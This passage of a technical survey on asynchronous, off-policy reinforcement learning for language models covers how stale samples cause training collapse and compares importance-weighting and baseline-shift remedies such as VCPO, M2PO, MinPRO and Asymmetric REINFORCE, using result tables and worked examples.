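| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9% | 32.9% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 48.0% | 53.7% |

These results are good evidence that alignment contributes to collapse and isn't just a symptom, but they aren't conclusive. GAC also shortens the steps, which might help regardless of their direction. A control run with equally shortened steps would settle this.

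The theory behind GAC is weaker than the experiments. Xu and colleagues derive an upper bound on how large the gradient can remain. The bound grows with the square of the bias that staleness introduces, but a looser upper bound doesn't prove that training diverges. The alignment term also enters the bound with a minus sign, so their explanation requires the squared bias to grow enough to outweigh it.

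### Lag and learning rate together

Since drift depends on the learning rate as well as the lag, Song and colleagues varied both. They trained two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 competition maths problems, using four constant learning rates and synchronisation intervals (S) of 8, 16 and 32. They used ordinary GRPO with clipping and a small KL penalty, and no other correction for staleness. They also trained Qwen3-8B on a different maths dataset, only at S = 16. The table gives the number of updates before collapse, which was the same for both Llama models.

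| Learning rate | Llama, S = 8 | Llama, S = 16 | Llama, S = 32 | Qwen3-8B, S = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | 320 | stable |

Whether a Llama run collapses depends on the product of the interval S and the learning rate η. Every run with Sη up to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ was stable, and every run with Sη of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. The largest stable learning rate therefore falls roughly as 1/S.

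For each model, the time to collapse depends only on the learning rate η, at least at this resolution. The number of updates before collapse multiplied by η is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ in every collapsed Llama run and 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ in every collapsed Qwen run. Halving the learning rate of an unstable run doubles the time to collapse, but the learner's weights have moved about as far by then.

A lower learning rate can thus delay collapse without preventing it. At S = 32, reducing the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ only moves the collapse from update 32 to update 320, so a run stopped at update 300 would have looked stable. A slightly larger reduction, to 8 × 10⁻⁸, does solve the problem. The 3-billion-parameter model trained at that rate for about 1,400 updates without collapsing, although the collapse formula would have predicted failure at update 400. Training at three lower rates was stable for just as long.

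The 1/S rule also limits how much time asynchrony can save. In the earlier example based on the bounds of Lu and colleagues, raising the permitted lag from 7 to 31 lowers the maximum time per update from 63 minutes to 52. A run already at the stability limit would have to cut its learning rate by three quarters to save those 11 minutes, and would probably learn more slowly overall.

The collapse times are approximate. Song and colleagues record a collapse at the first refresh of the behaviour policy whose samples show the drop in reward, so all times are multiples of S. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the run with S = 8 failed between updates 56 and 64, but the run with S = 32 could have failed anywhere between 32 and 64. Most settings used one random seed. For the larger Llama model at S = 32, two more seeds gave the same recorded times.

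This coarse resolution partly reconciles the results with those for GAC, where raising the lag from 8 to 32 shortened the time to collapse by about 40%. A change of that size would fit inside the intervals at 5 × 10⁻⁷. The set-ups also differed: Xu and colleagues held the lag constant and sampled at a temperature of 0.6, while in the other experiment the lag rose between refreshes and the temperature was 1. It is therefore safer to conclude that lag has a modest effect on the time to collapse than that it has none.

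### How the drift could sustain itself

Song and colleagues explain both patterns with a feedback model. They write the stale update as the fresh update plus a bias. If the gradients change smoothly with the parameters and the updates are bounded, the bias is at most a constant times kη, where k is the current lag. The bias vanishes at each refresh and can grow until the next one.

The bound limits the size of the bias but not its direction. If the bias points in the direction the learner has just moved, it adds to that movement, which widens the gap between π and μ and makes the bias larger. In the model, noise in the gradients interrupts this drift when the average lag times η is below a threshold. Above the threshold, the drift continues from one refresh to the next. Since the average lag is (S − 1)/2, the largest stable learning rate falls roughly as 1/S.

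The timing of collapse depends on the optimiser. AdamW, the optimiser used here, divides each parameter's average gradient by its recent typical size, so a parameter with a steady gradient moves by about η per update, however strong the gradient is. More lag strengthens the drift signal, but once the direction is steady it can't make the learner move faster. If training collapses when the parameters have moved a distance R from the start, and they move vη per update, the collapse comes after R/(vη) updates, a number that doesn't depend directly on S.

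The model needs several assumptions that the experiments do not test. The drift has to keep the same direction through each refresh, even though the bias briefly disappears. R and v have to be about the same at every S. And the bias has to reinforce the drift, which GRPO does not guarantee.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, stale samples can make its steps too large or too small. Suppose μ solves a hard prompt 10% of the time and the learner now solves it 30% of the time. The standard deviation is 0.30 for μ and 0.46 for the learner, so dividing by the stale value makes the step about 1.5 times too large and reinforces the learner's drift from μ. On an easy prompt, where the success rate has risen from 70% to 90%, dividing by the stale value makes the step about a third too small. Song and colleagues show that, for large groups, the effect changes sign at a success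 rate of one half, and that it vanishes in groups of two or three answers. Clipping works against the drift. Comparing stale and fresh gradients at the same parameters would show which effect is larger, and they list that comparison as a check the model still needs.

This explanation applies to successes as well as failures. The oversized step on a hard prompt pushes the model towards correct answers, but it can still do damage by overshooting. The scaling results are therefore evidence about staleness in general. The argument that failures are especially dangerous rests on the unbounded term and on experiments such as the one by Le Roux and colleagues, in which training on successes alone remained stable.

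The feedback model also casts doubt on the gradient cosine as an early warning of collapse. At S = 32 and a rate of 10⁻⁷, the cosine fell to about 0.05, as in a stable run, and rose again only shortly before the collapse. Song and colleagues suggest that parameters with noisy gradients dominate the measurement and can hide a steady drift in the others. GAC reacts only when the cosine rises, so it might have little time to correct a run near the stability limit.

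### Lag and mismatch in a larger model

Larger models can also collapse at high lag. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. With S = 1, the benchmark score stayed near 0.30. With S = 8, it peaked higher, near 0.34, but then fell to about 0.14 by step 449.

The logarithm of each token's importance ratio can be split into two parts, one from the updates made since the sample was generated and the other from the mismatch between generation and training software, including differences in which experts they choose. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that *GAC* does not make this distinction. *GAC*'s runs with fresh samples were stable, so the software mismatch alone did not cause collapse there, but it may have added to the effect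 of lag. Refreshing μ more often reduces only the part that comes from the updates.

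## Correcting stale samples with importance weights

The standard remedy for stale samples is to multiply every update by the importance ratio w = π(y)/μ(y), by the same rule for successes and failures. The expected update becomes

Σ μ(y) · (π(y)/μ(y)) · (r(y) − V) ∇log π(y) = Σ π(y) (r(y) − V) ∇log π(y)

because μ(y) cancels. The right-hand side is the expected update for fresh samples, so it equals ∇J, and the baseline V has no effect on it. The weight also removes the excessive push on old failures, because a wrong answer that the learner now gives far less often than μ did gets a small weight.

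The correction requires that μ can generate every answer that π can, because weighting cannot account for answers that never appear in the data. Sampling from the model's full distribution meets this condition, but settings that exclude unlikely tokens can violate it. In practice, noise is a bigger problem than missing answers.

### Long answers and uneven weights

The weight of an answer is the product of its token ratios. If the learner makes every token 1% more probable than the older policy did, a 1,000-token answer has a weight of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If it makes every token 1% less probable, the weight is about 0.00004. In the same batch, the first answer would count almost 500 million times as much as the second.

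Real ratios vary in both directions and partly cancel, but a few answers can still carry most of the total weight. The effective sample size (ESS) measures how evenly the weights are spread:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

Dividing the ESS by the number of samples n gives the ESS ratio, (Σw)²/(nΣw²), which is 1 when all weights are equal and 1/n when one answer has all the weight. For example, if four answers have weights of 3.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the weights sum to 4 and their squares to 11.7. The ESS is then 16/11.7 ≈ 1.4, meaning the four answers are worth about 1.4 equally weighted ones, and the ratio is 0.34.

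The ESS ratio falls quickly as answers get longer. If the log-ratios of the tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.03, or about 3% in the ratios themselves, the ESS ratio in a very large batch is about 0.41 for answers of 1,000 tokens, 0.17 for 2,000 and 0.03 for 4,000.

If weights and gradients are not strongly correlated, the variance of the averaged gradient is roughly the variance of one answer's gradient divided by the ESS. But the ESS only measures how even the weights are. If every weight in a batch were 0.001, the ratio of ESS to batch size would be 1, even though the learner now puts most of its probability on answers that the batch does not contain.

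### Collapse at a lag of 10 updates

*Stable Asynchrony*, by Luke Huang and colleagues, links a drop in effective sample size (ESS) to training collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths with a lag of up to 10 updates, using one importance weight per answer, capped at 8. The ESS ratio declined and then plunged, the KL divergence between the two policies spiked, and reward and accuracy dropped abruptly. A smaller model showed the same pattern on school maths at a lag of 12. On Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, the smaller model's accuracy fell almost to zero within about 50 updates.

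This order of events fits their explanation that a few heavily weighted answers dominate the updates, but it doesn't prove it. The ESS also falls whenever π moves away from μ, so a steady drift like the one Song and colleagues describe would cause the same drop. Cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ made the run more stable, as their results would suggest, but it also slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy.

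Huang and colleagues therefore reduce the learning rate only when the weights become uneven. Their method, variance controlled policy optimization (VCPO), multiplies the rate by √(current ESS ratio / ESS ratio for fresh samples). If the ESS ratio falls from 1 to 0.25, the learning rate halves. The square root comes from a common rule of thumb for Adam-type optimisers, which scales the learning rate with the square root of the batch size.

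VCPO also changes the baseline. Since the weights make the expected update independent of V, V can serve purely to reduce variance. The best choice is

V = Σ w² ‖g‖² r / Σ w² ‖g‖²

where ‖g‖ is the length of an answer's gradient ∇log π(y). In the four-answer example, suppose that the answer with weight 3.4 is the only success and that all gradients are equally long. With the group mean of 0.25 as baseline, the success would enter the update with a factor of 3.4 × 0.75 = 2.55. The new baseline is 11.56/11.7 ≈ 0.99, which reduces that factor to about 0.04. The failures get −0.30, −0.20 and −0.10, so the heavy answer no longer dominates. Computing V from the same answers does introduce some bias. Measuring the gradient lengths adds 19% to the time per update.

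| Task | Synchronous accuracy | GPU-hours | VCPO accuracy | GPU-hours | Maximum lag for VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 38.4% | 143.2 | 41.9% | 89.6 | 10 |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 72.0% | 134.4 | 71.6% | 92.8 | 10 |
| Maths with software tools (AIME 2025) | 26.7% | 420.2 | 27.8% | 168.9 | 2 |

The reported 2.5-fold speed-up comes from the last row. Part of it is due to reaching the target in 220 updates instead of 300, and the rest to each update being about 1.8 times as fast. Each of the two changes improved stability on its own, and combining them worked best. The 7-billion-parameter model also trained stably at a lag of 128.

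### Limiting the weights directly

Most methods accept some bias to reduce noise. PPO and GRPO usually weight each token by its own ratio. This avoids the enormous values that can come from multiplying ratios across an answer, but it doesn't correct for changes in the probability of the preceding text under the learner.

Truncated importance sampling keeps the ratio but caps it, using min(w, c) as the weight. With c = 8, an answer with a ratio of 50 counts as if the ratio were 8. The cap therefore underweights the answers that the learner has come to favour most, and the expected update leans back towards μ. Masking goes further and discards any answer or token whose ratio exceeds the limit. (Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE, a later section's subject, truncates only the weights of failures.)

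Huang and colleagues compared truncation and masking on school maths at a lag of 12, with caps of 2 and 8. Truncating whole-answer ratios at 8 delayed collapse longest, but no setting reliably prevented it. Masking whole answers sometimes removed nearly the entire batch. They deliberately made the test hard by using older processors that enlarge the numerical mismatch between generation and training.

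Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) also uses one ratio per answer, but takes the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product. For a thousand ratios of 1.01, the mean is 1.01, while the product is about 21,000. This mean is not the true importance ratio, and one clipping decision can remove every token of an answer, including those whose probability has hardly changed. The clipping limits have to be very narrow because even an upper limit of 1.0004 allows the product for a 1,000-token answer to reach about 1.5.

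### Clipping against a more recent policy

In ordinary PPO, the old policy has two jobs. It supplies the denominator of the importance ratio, and it is the centre of the range beyond which clipping stops an update. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, pointed out that only the first job requires the policy that generated the data. For the second, any recent version will do. They call it the proximal policy, here π′, and their decoupled objective is

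(π′/μ) · min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ), with ρ = π/π′

In the two-answer example, the correct answer C has a probability of 0.5 under μ and 0.8 under the learner. Its ratio is therefore 1.6, and ordinary clipping at ε = 0.2 blocks it. If π′ is the learner just before the update, ρ starts at 1, so C contributes with a weight of 1.6 and its probability can rise to 0.96 before clipping stops it. Clipping then limits how far the policy moves in each update, rather than its total distance from μ.

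Hilton and colleagues tested this on 16 video games by delaying the data by a fixed number of rounds. Decoupled PPO lost little performance until the data was about 8 rounds old, or over 500,000 game steps. PPO that used the recent policy both to compute the weights and to limit updates became highly unstable at small delays, because its weights were wrong. PPO that used the behaviour policy for both learned too slowly at small delays, but the tighter limit on updates helped when the data was very stale.

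Fu and colleagues applied decoupled PPO to language models in AReaL. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a competition exam, where synchronous training reached 42.0%. With a permitted lag of 4, ordinary PPO scored 23.3% and decoupled PPO 42.2%. Their respective scores were 35.7% and 41.0% at a lag of 8, 35.8% and 38.7% at 16, and 34.0% and 36.9% with no limit. Decoupling helped at every setting, but it didn't fully make up for very old data. The gap at a lag of 4 probably overstates the benefit, since ordinary PPO did much better at a lag of 8, which suggests that one run went badly wrong.

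The method needs the probability of every token under π′. Computing these probabilities takes an extra pass through the model at each training step, so *A-3PO* (Li, Shen and Wu) proposes an approximation. When generation and training use separate software, the learner also needs the probabilities that the training software would have computed with the old weights, to tell numerical mismatch from staleness. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (Di, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that asynchronous systems often no longer have these values when an answer arrives. A single ratio then mixes both errors, and a threshold meant for one also acts on the other.

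### M2PO and data 256 updates old

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, kept μ as the reference but replaced the fixed clipping range. Their method, Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization (M2PO), averages the squared log-ratio over the tokens of a batch:

M₂ = (1/N) Σ (log(π/μ))²

If M₂ exceeds 0.04, M2PO removes the token with the largest squared log-ratio and repeats until M₂ no longer exceeds that limit. A value of 0.04 corresponds to a typical change of about 20% in a token's probability. M₂ uses squared log-ratios because positive and negative ones would otherwise cancel, as they can in a KL estimate, and hide large changes. Like clipping, M2PO applies only to tokens whose probabilities the update would move further from those under μ.

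Suppose 100 tokens come from successes, 95 with a ratio of 1.05, four with 1.3 and one with 10. Clipping at 1.2 removes the gradient of five tokens. M₂ is 0.058, but it drops to 0.005 without the token whose ratio is 10, so M2PO removes only that token. Unlike clipping, M2PO does not limit each token's ratio, so a large ratio can pass if the rest of the batch has changed little.

To test extreme staleness, Zheng and colleagues stored each answer for 256 updates and then used it once. Each training step made four updates, so the lag ranged from 256 to 259 updates, compared with 0 to 3 in the "fresh" runs. Until the first stored answers were old enough, the learner trained on answers from the starting model. The table gives average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks after training on a dataset of maths problems.

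| Model | GRPO, fresh | GRPO, lag 256 | GSPO, lag 256 | M2PO, lag 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 22.6% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 44.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 30.1% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 43.2% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | – | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | – | 52.6% |

M2PO matched or beat fresh GRPO on five of the six models and came within half a point on the other. It also did about as well as fresh GRPO on programming problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Where M2PO did better, the gain may come from the method rather than the old data. Comparing M2PO runs at different lags is a cleaner test of the effect of stale samples. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, runs at lags of 0, 32, 64, 128 and 256 all converged to nearly the same accuracy, though those at high lag improved more slowly at first.

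The scores come from the checkpoint with the best average on the same eight benchmarks, which raises every method's score and can hide a late decline. Clipped GRPO also lost accuracy here but did not collapse, even though a lag of 256 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ is far beyond the stability limit that Song and colleagues measured, so that limit apparently does not carry over between set-ups. Decoupled clipping did not stay stable at a lag of 256, which agrees with Hilton and colleagues' finding that very stale data needs a limit tied to μ.

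Attempts to reproduce M2PO have had mixed results. In *Stable Asynchrony*, it collapsed on school maths at a lag of 12, after masking almost all tokens in some updates. Huang and colleagues suspect that the ratios spread more widely than they would at a fixed lag because their batches mixed lags and included answers written by several model versions. The numerical mismatch of their processors may also have contributed. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2026), which also used a fixed delay, found M2PO to be one of the strongest methods.

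### Why training without clipping first succeeds

M2PO grew out of an experiment in which Zheng and colleagues removed clipping at a lag of 256 but kept the token ratios. Training without clipping did considerably better than clipped GRPO on the same stale data, and sometimes as well as GRPO on fresh data, before it eventually collapsed. They call this pattern "prosperity before collapse".

Removing the clipping helped, so much of GRPO's loss at high lag must come from what clipping discards rather than from old answers losing their value. On the 32-billion-parameter model at a lag of 256, clipping removed 1.22% of tokens and M2PO removed 0.06%. With fresh data, clipping removed 0.05%. The clipped tokens were few but important. In a sample of 90 million tokens, those with ratios furthest from 1 also had the highest entropy. Words that begin or redirect a step of reasoning, such as "First",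 "Thus" and "verify", were among the most frequently clipped.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* supports this independently. Widening the permitted range of the ratio from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 restored strong early learning from stale samples.

Zheng and colleagues show that stale data contained enough information to reach the same accuracy as fresh data on these tasks. This is weaker than their conclusion that stale data can be as informative as fresh data, because a dataset that provides less information per answer can still lead to the same final score if training is long enough. Their theoretical account is also incomplete. It treats the unclipped gradient as unbiased and attributes the eventual collapse to variance, but they weight each token by its own ratio, which doesn't correct for the change in the probability of the preceding text.

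### Putting the preceding text back into the weight

Lei and colleagues derive the exact weight for a token, which is the product of all ratios up to and including its own. They call this the prefix importance ratio. It leaves out the ratios of later tokens because the advantage in their theorem is an average over the learner's possible continuations. GRPO instead uses the reward of a single continuation sampled from μ, so even this weight is an approximation in practice.

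The product has the same noise problem as the whole-answer ratio, and the noise gets worse towards the end of the text. Minimum Prefix Ratio (MinPRO) replaces the product with the token's own ratio times the smallest ratio among the tokens before it, capped at 5. If one earlier token has a ratio of 0.05, a later token with a ratio of 1 gets a weight of 0.05 instead of 1. If two earlier tokens have ratios of 0.05, the exact weight is 0.0025, but MinPRO still uses 0.05.

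The experiments used Qwen3-8B, trained on competition maths with 16 updates per training step and delays of zero, two or four steps. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks. CISPO, the closest comparison, uses each token's own ratio with the same cap and no prefix term.

| Lag in updates | GRPO | GSPO | CISPO | M2PO | MinPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 57.8% | 59.2% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 59.3% |
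| 32–47 | 46.4% | 50.0% | 56.8% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| 64–79 | 47.0% | 48.2% | 56.6% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

At a lag of 256 to 271, MinPRO still reached 57.2%. It had the highest average on a 14-billion-parameter model, 62.6% against 62.1% for M2PO, and the steadiest rewards on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Its margins over M2PO are small enough to be chance, but both methods beat GRPO at high lag by too much for chance to explain.

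A comparison of prefix terms at a lag of 64 to 79 shows how much noise matters. The full product, which is the exact weight apart from the cap, scored 52.7%, while CISPO, which ignores the prefix, scored 56.6%. The geometric mean of the ratios scored 57.3% and the minimum 58.3%.

MinPRO's stability comes with a large bias. Exact weights average 1 over samples from μ, but MinPRO's averaged about 0.25 in the first tenth of an answer and 0.20 in the last tenth. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from these averages whether the tokens MinPRO suppresses include useful new reasoning steps.

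## Asymmetric REINFORCE: lowering the baseline

Arnal and colleagues avoid the noise of importance weights by leaving the weights out altogether. Their method, Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE), is plain REINFORCE on samples from the behaviour policy μ, with a baseline V slightly below the average reward of those samples. It maximises

J(π) = Σ μ(y) (r(y) − V) log π(y)

Asymmetric REINFORCE uses no importance ratio, clipping or KL penalty, so the baseline V is the only new hyperparameter to tune. Arnal and colleagues presented the method at NeurIPS 2025.

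Intuitively, a model learns more from its own failures than from another model's. It may no longer make the mistakes that an older version made, so reducing their probability further helps little, but it can still learn from the older version's correct answers.

A small shift changes the weights only slightly. Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct and rewards are +1 and −1, as in the language-model runs described below. If the baseline V is the average reward, −0.5, each success has a weight of 1.5 and each failure −0.5, so the upward and downward weights both total 3. Lowering V by 0.1 changes the weights to 1.6 and −0.4. Failures still have negative weight, but the upward total is now 3.2 and the downward total 2.4.

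### Where training ends up

Arnal and colleagues analyse a policy with a separate logit for each answer, trained on samples from a fixed μ that gives every answer some probability. Write m for the average reward of μ, and a(y) for μ(y)(r(y) − V). Leaving the learning rate aside, the expected step in the logit of answer y is

a(y) − (m − V) π(y)

The first term stays constant during training. If V is below m, the second term pushes an answer's logit down harder as the answer becomes more probable, so training settles on a mixture of answers. If V equals m, the second term is zero, so each logit changes at a constant rate and the answer whose logit grows fastest eventually takes all the probability. If V is above m, the second term changes sign and favours whichever answer is already the most probable.

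Their first theorem describes the policy π* that training approaches:

- If V < m, then π*(y) = max(a(y) − τ, 0) / (m − V), where the threshold τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The starting policy has no effect on the result.
- If V = m, only the answers with the largest a(y) survive, which usually means a single answer.
- If V > m, the result depends on the starting policy.

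As V rises towards m, the support of π* can lose answers but not gain any. For REINFORCE on fresh samples, however, the stable end points are the policies that give only the best answers, whatever the baseline.

Suppose three answers have rewards (0, 0.6, 1) and the older policy is μ = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), so m = 0.34. At V = 0.2, a(y) is (−0.1, 0.16, 0.08) and m − V is 0.14. If only the second and third answers keep positive probability, τ must satisfy (0.16 − τ) + (0.08 − τ) = 0.14, which gives τ = 0.05. The limit policy is therefore (0, 0.11/0.14, 0.03/0.14), or about (0, 0.79, 0.21).

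At V = 0.3, a(y) is (−0.15, 0.12, 0.07) and m − V is 0.04. If the second and third answers both kept positive probability, the same calculation would give τ = 0.075. That is more than the third answer's a(y) of 0.07, so the third answer's probability must be zero, even though it is the best answer and V is still below the average reward. With only the second answer left, τ is 0.08 and the limit is (0, 1, 0).

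### Repeating the procedure

In practice μ is an older copy of the learner, and each refresh starts a new round with the latest policy as μ. The second theorem covers these repeated rounds, assuming each one runs until it reaches its limit policy. If V is below m at the start, no round lowers the expected reward. The probability of all answers except the best survivors of the first round shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Those survivors include the best answer overall only if V is below a critical value V₀.

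The proof of improvement is short. For every surviving answer, the formula for π* gives r(y) = V + ((m − V)π*(y) + τ)/μ(y). Averaging this over π* gives an expected reward of

V + (m − V) Σ π*(y)²/μ(y) + τ Σ π*(y)/μ(y)

The first sum is at least 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and τ is never negative, so the total is at least V + (m − V) = m.

After the first round, every surviving answer has a reward above V, or equal to it in borderline cases, and τ stays at zero. Each further round multiplies an answer's probability by r(y) − V and rescales. The ratio of the best answer's probability to the second-best's therefore grows each round by a factor of 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 at V = 0 and 0.8/0.4 = 2 at V = 0.2.

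| V | τ in round 1 | Policy after round 1 | Its average reward | Best answer after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | (0.37, 0.48, 0.15) | 0.44 | 41% | 70% |
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0.71, 0.29) | 0.72 | 76% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | (0, 0.79, 0.21) | 0.69 | 81% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 0% | 0% |

The table shows the trade-off that Arnal and colleagues describe. A very low baseline is safe but slow. Raising it speeds up learning, but if it is too high, training permanently eliminates the best answer. In this example, V₀ is 2/7 (about 0.286), which is 0.05 below the average reward, but the necessary margin varies from problem to problem. In the three-answer example of Yao and colleagues, the rewards are (0, 0.8, 1) and μ = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The average reward is 0.58 and the formula for π* gives V₀ = 0.40, so a baseline 0.1 below the average would still lose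 the best answer.

The formula also shows that giving failures some weight removes them much sooner than imitating the successes alone. In the first example, at V = 0, the worthless answer has a(y) = τ = 0, and its probability falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. At V = 0.2, its probability falls exponentially.

With 0/1 rewards, all correct answers are equally good, so a high baseline reduces their variety but not the expected reward. Suppose that μ gives one correct solution a probability of 0.3, another 0.1, and wrong answers 0.6 in total. Training moves the two solutions' probabilities to 75% and 25% with a baseline of V = 0, to 90% and 10% with V = 0.2, and to 100% and 0% with V = 0.3. Expected reward is 1 in all three cases.

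### A bandit with 100 arms

Arnal and colleagues first tested the theory on a bandit problem, in which each action, or arm, gives a reward and has no further consequences. They drew the expected rewards of 100 arms at random between 0 and 1. The behaviour policy chose some arms far more often than others, regardless of reward. The most likely arm had a probability of about 9.5%, roughly 20,000 times that of the least likely. The policy's average reward was 0.54.

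In a single round with μ fixed, the learner did better as V rose to somewhat below 0.54. No baseline brought its expected reward above about 0.89, although the best arm had a reward of 0.999. Fewer arms survived as V rose, but many remained until V reached 0.54, when only one was left.

They then ran 40 rounds of 500 updates, refreshing μ after each round. Every round improved on the one before when V was below 0.54, but at 0.54 or above, the policy got stuck on a mediocre arm and later rounds didn't change it. Baselines of 0.525 and 0.54, both just under the exact average, also led to worse final policies than baselines of 0.5 or less. A baseline that works well in a single round can therefore be too high for repeated training, which is a risk when tuning V on short runs.

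### The language-model runs

Different prompts have different average rewards, so a single V can't be just below all of them. For language models, Arnal and colleagues therefore use the group mean plus a constant shift as the baseline. A shift of zero corresponds to V = m for every prompt.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH, a dataset of 12,500 high-school problems. The model generated 8 answers per prompt, each update used 128 answers, and μ changed only once every 250 updates. The Llama model's learning rate was very low, at 6 × 10⁻⁸, but multiplying it by the synchronisation interval gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, about five times the smallest product at which Song and colleagues saw Llama models collapse under GRPO. That threshold does not carry over exactly between set-ups, but the comparison suggests that the low learning rate alone did not make the test easy.

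The experiments covered eight shifts from −0.5 to +0.3, with three random seeds each. Among the negative shifts, training accuracy tended to be higher the closer the shift was to zero, and test accuracy followed the same pattern less strongly. At zero and above, accuracy on both training and test problems collapsed. The collapse came earlier with larger positive shifts, and only at the very end of the run with a shift of zero. The Qwen model behaved the same way.

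In seven more Llama runs with a shift of zero, training collapsed every time, while seven runs with a shift of −0.1 stayed stable. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rewards were +1 and −1, so a shift of −0.1 is equivalent to only −0.05 with rewards of 0 and 1.

The theorem does not fully predict the collapse. At V = m the values of a(y) sum to zero, so the largest is positive and the surviving answer has an above-average reward. A policy with separate logits would therefore lose variety at this baseline, but its reward would still rise. Arnal and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that a language model must keep its answers diverse to solve many different problems, and entropy did fall faster in the runs with higher baselines. The unbounded push on stale failures would also explain the collapse, and these experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

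Arnal and colleagues call for larger experiments before drawing firm conclusions about language models. They did not combine the baseline shift with importance ratios or a KL penalty. They also did not train repeatedly on the same samples, although that was one of their original motivations; later work pairs AsymRE with a replay buffer. Their theorems treat each prompt as a separate problem and concern the training objective, not accuracy on new problems. They compared AsymRE only with itself at different baselines, so their runs show that the shift stabilises REINFORCE but not that AsymRE beats clipped GRPO.

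### A theory of failures or a regulariser

The shift has another interpretation that does not mention failures. If V lies β below the average reward m, then r(y) − V = (r(y) − m) + β, and the objective splits in two:

J(π) = Σ μ(y) (r(y) − m) log π(y) + β Σ μ(y) log π(y)

The first part is REINFORCE with the average as its baseline. The second makes every sample more probable regardless of its reward, so it trains the learner to imitate μ. It equals −β KL(μ‖π) plus a constant. Yao and colleagues therefore interpret AsymRE as ordinary group-relative REINFORCE plus a regulariser, a penalty that keeps the learner near an older version of itself. They call the original bandit analysis ad hoc, though their own analysis gives no guarantee of improvement or convergence.

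Le Roux and colleagues had already derived a more general version. They show that REINFORCE on samples from μ minimises a loss with four parts:

L(π) = C + R⁺ KL(μ⁺‖π) − R⁻ KL(μ⁻‖π) − V KL(μ‖π)

C does not depend on π. R⁺ is the total positive reward under μ, Σ μ(y) r(y) over the answers with r > 0, and μ⁺ is the distribution that weights those answers in proportion to μ(y) r(y). R⁻ and μ⁻ are defined the same way for negative rewards, with |r| in place of r. The learner moves towards the successes of μ and away from its failures. The last term is the baseline's effect described earlier, which pulls the learner towards μ or pushes it away, depending on the sign of V.

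The sign of V depends on how one scores the answers, so zero is not a natural dividing line. With 0/1 rewards there are no negative rewards and R⁻ is zero. Let p be the share of successes under μ, and let μ⁻ now stand for μ restricted to the answers with reward 0. Splitting the last term into successes and failures then gives

L(π) = C′ + p(1 − V) KL(μ⁺‖π) − V(1 − p) KL(μ⁻‖π)

The pull towards the successes has strength p(1 − V), and the push away from the failures has strength V(1 − p). The difference is p − V, so the pull is stronger exactly when the baseline V is below the average reward p. The tipping point in the theorem of Arnal and colleagues is V = p.

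A baseline just below the average weakens the push away from failures but does not remove it, so stability is not guaranteed in general. Le Roux and colleagues found such a guarantee only when the baseline equals the worst reward. In line with this, the AsymRE paper proves that for any V between the worst and the average reward, the probabilities converge but the logits grow without limit. Refreshing μ helps in practice because it removes failures that the learner no longer produces from the data. The stability at −0.1 is therefore an empirical result for runs of up to about 2,000 updates with regular refreshes, and it might not hold with much longer intervals between refreshes.

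### Does the interpretation matter?

Both interpretations describe the same update, and they are hard to distinguish when there are only two reward levels. In any group with both successes and failures, giving less weight to the failures is the same as adding imitation, apart from the overall step size. For example, weights of 1.5 and −0.4 have the same ratio as 1.58 and −0.42, which are the weights for a baseline 0.08 below the mean.

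Uniform groups, where the answers are all correct or all wrong, help show whether the shift only reduces learning from failures or also keeps the learner close to μ. If all 8 answers are wrong, the mean reward is −1, and a shift of −0.1 gives each answer a weight of +0.1. AsymRE then trains the learner to repeat its old mistakes. This can also happen in mixed groups. With a shift of −0.5 and one correct answer out of 8, the seven wrong answers each get a weight of +0.25. If the aim were only to learn less from failures, their weight should not rise above zero. A positive weight makes sense only as a way to stay close to μ. Running AsymRE with and without the shift in uniform groups would show how much of the stability comes from imitation alone.

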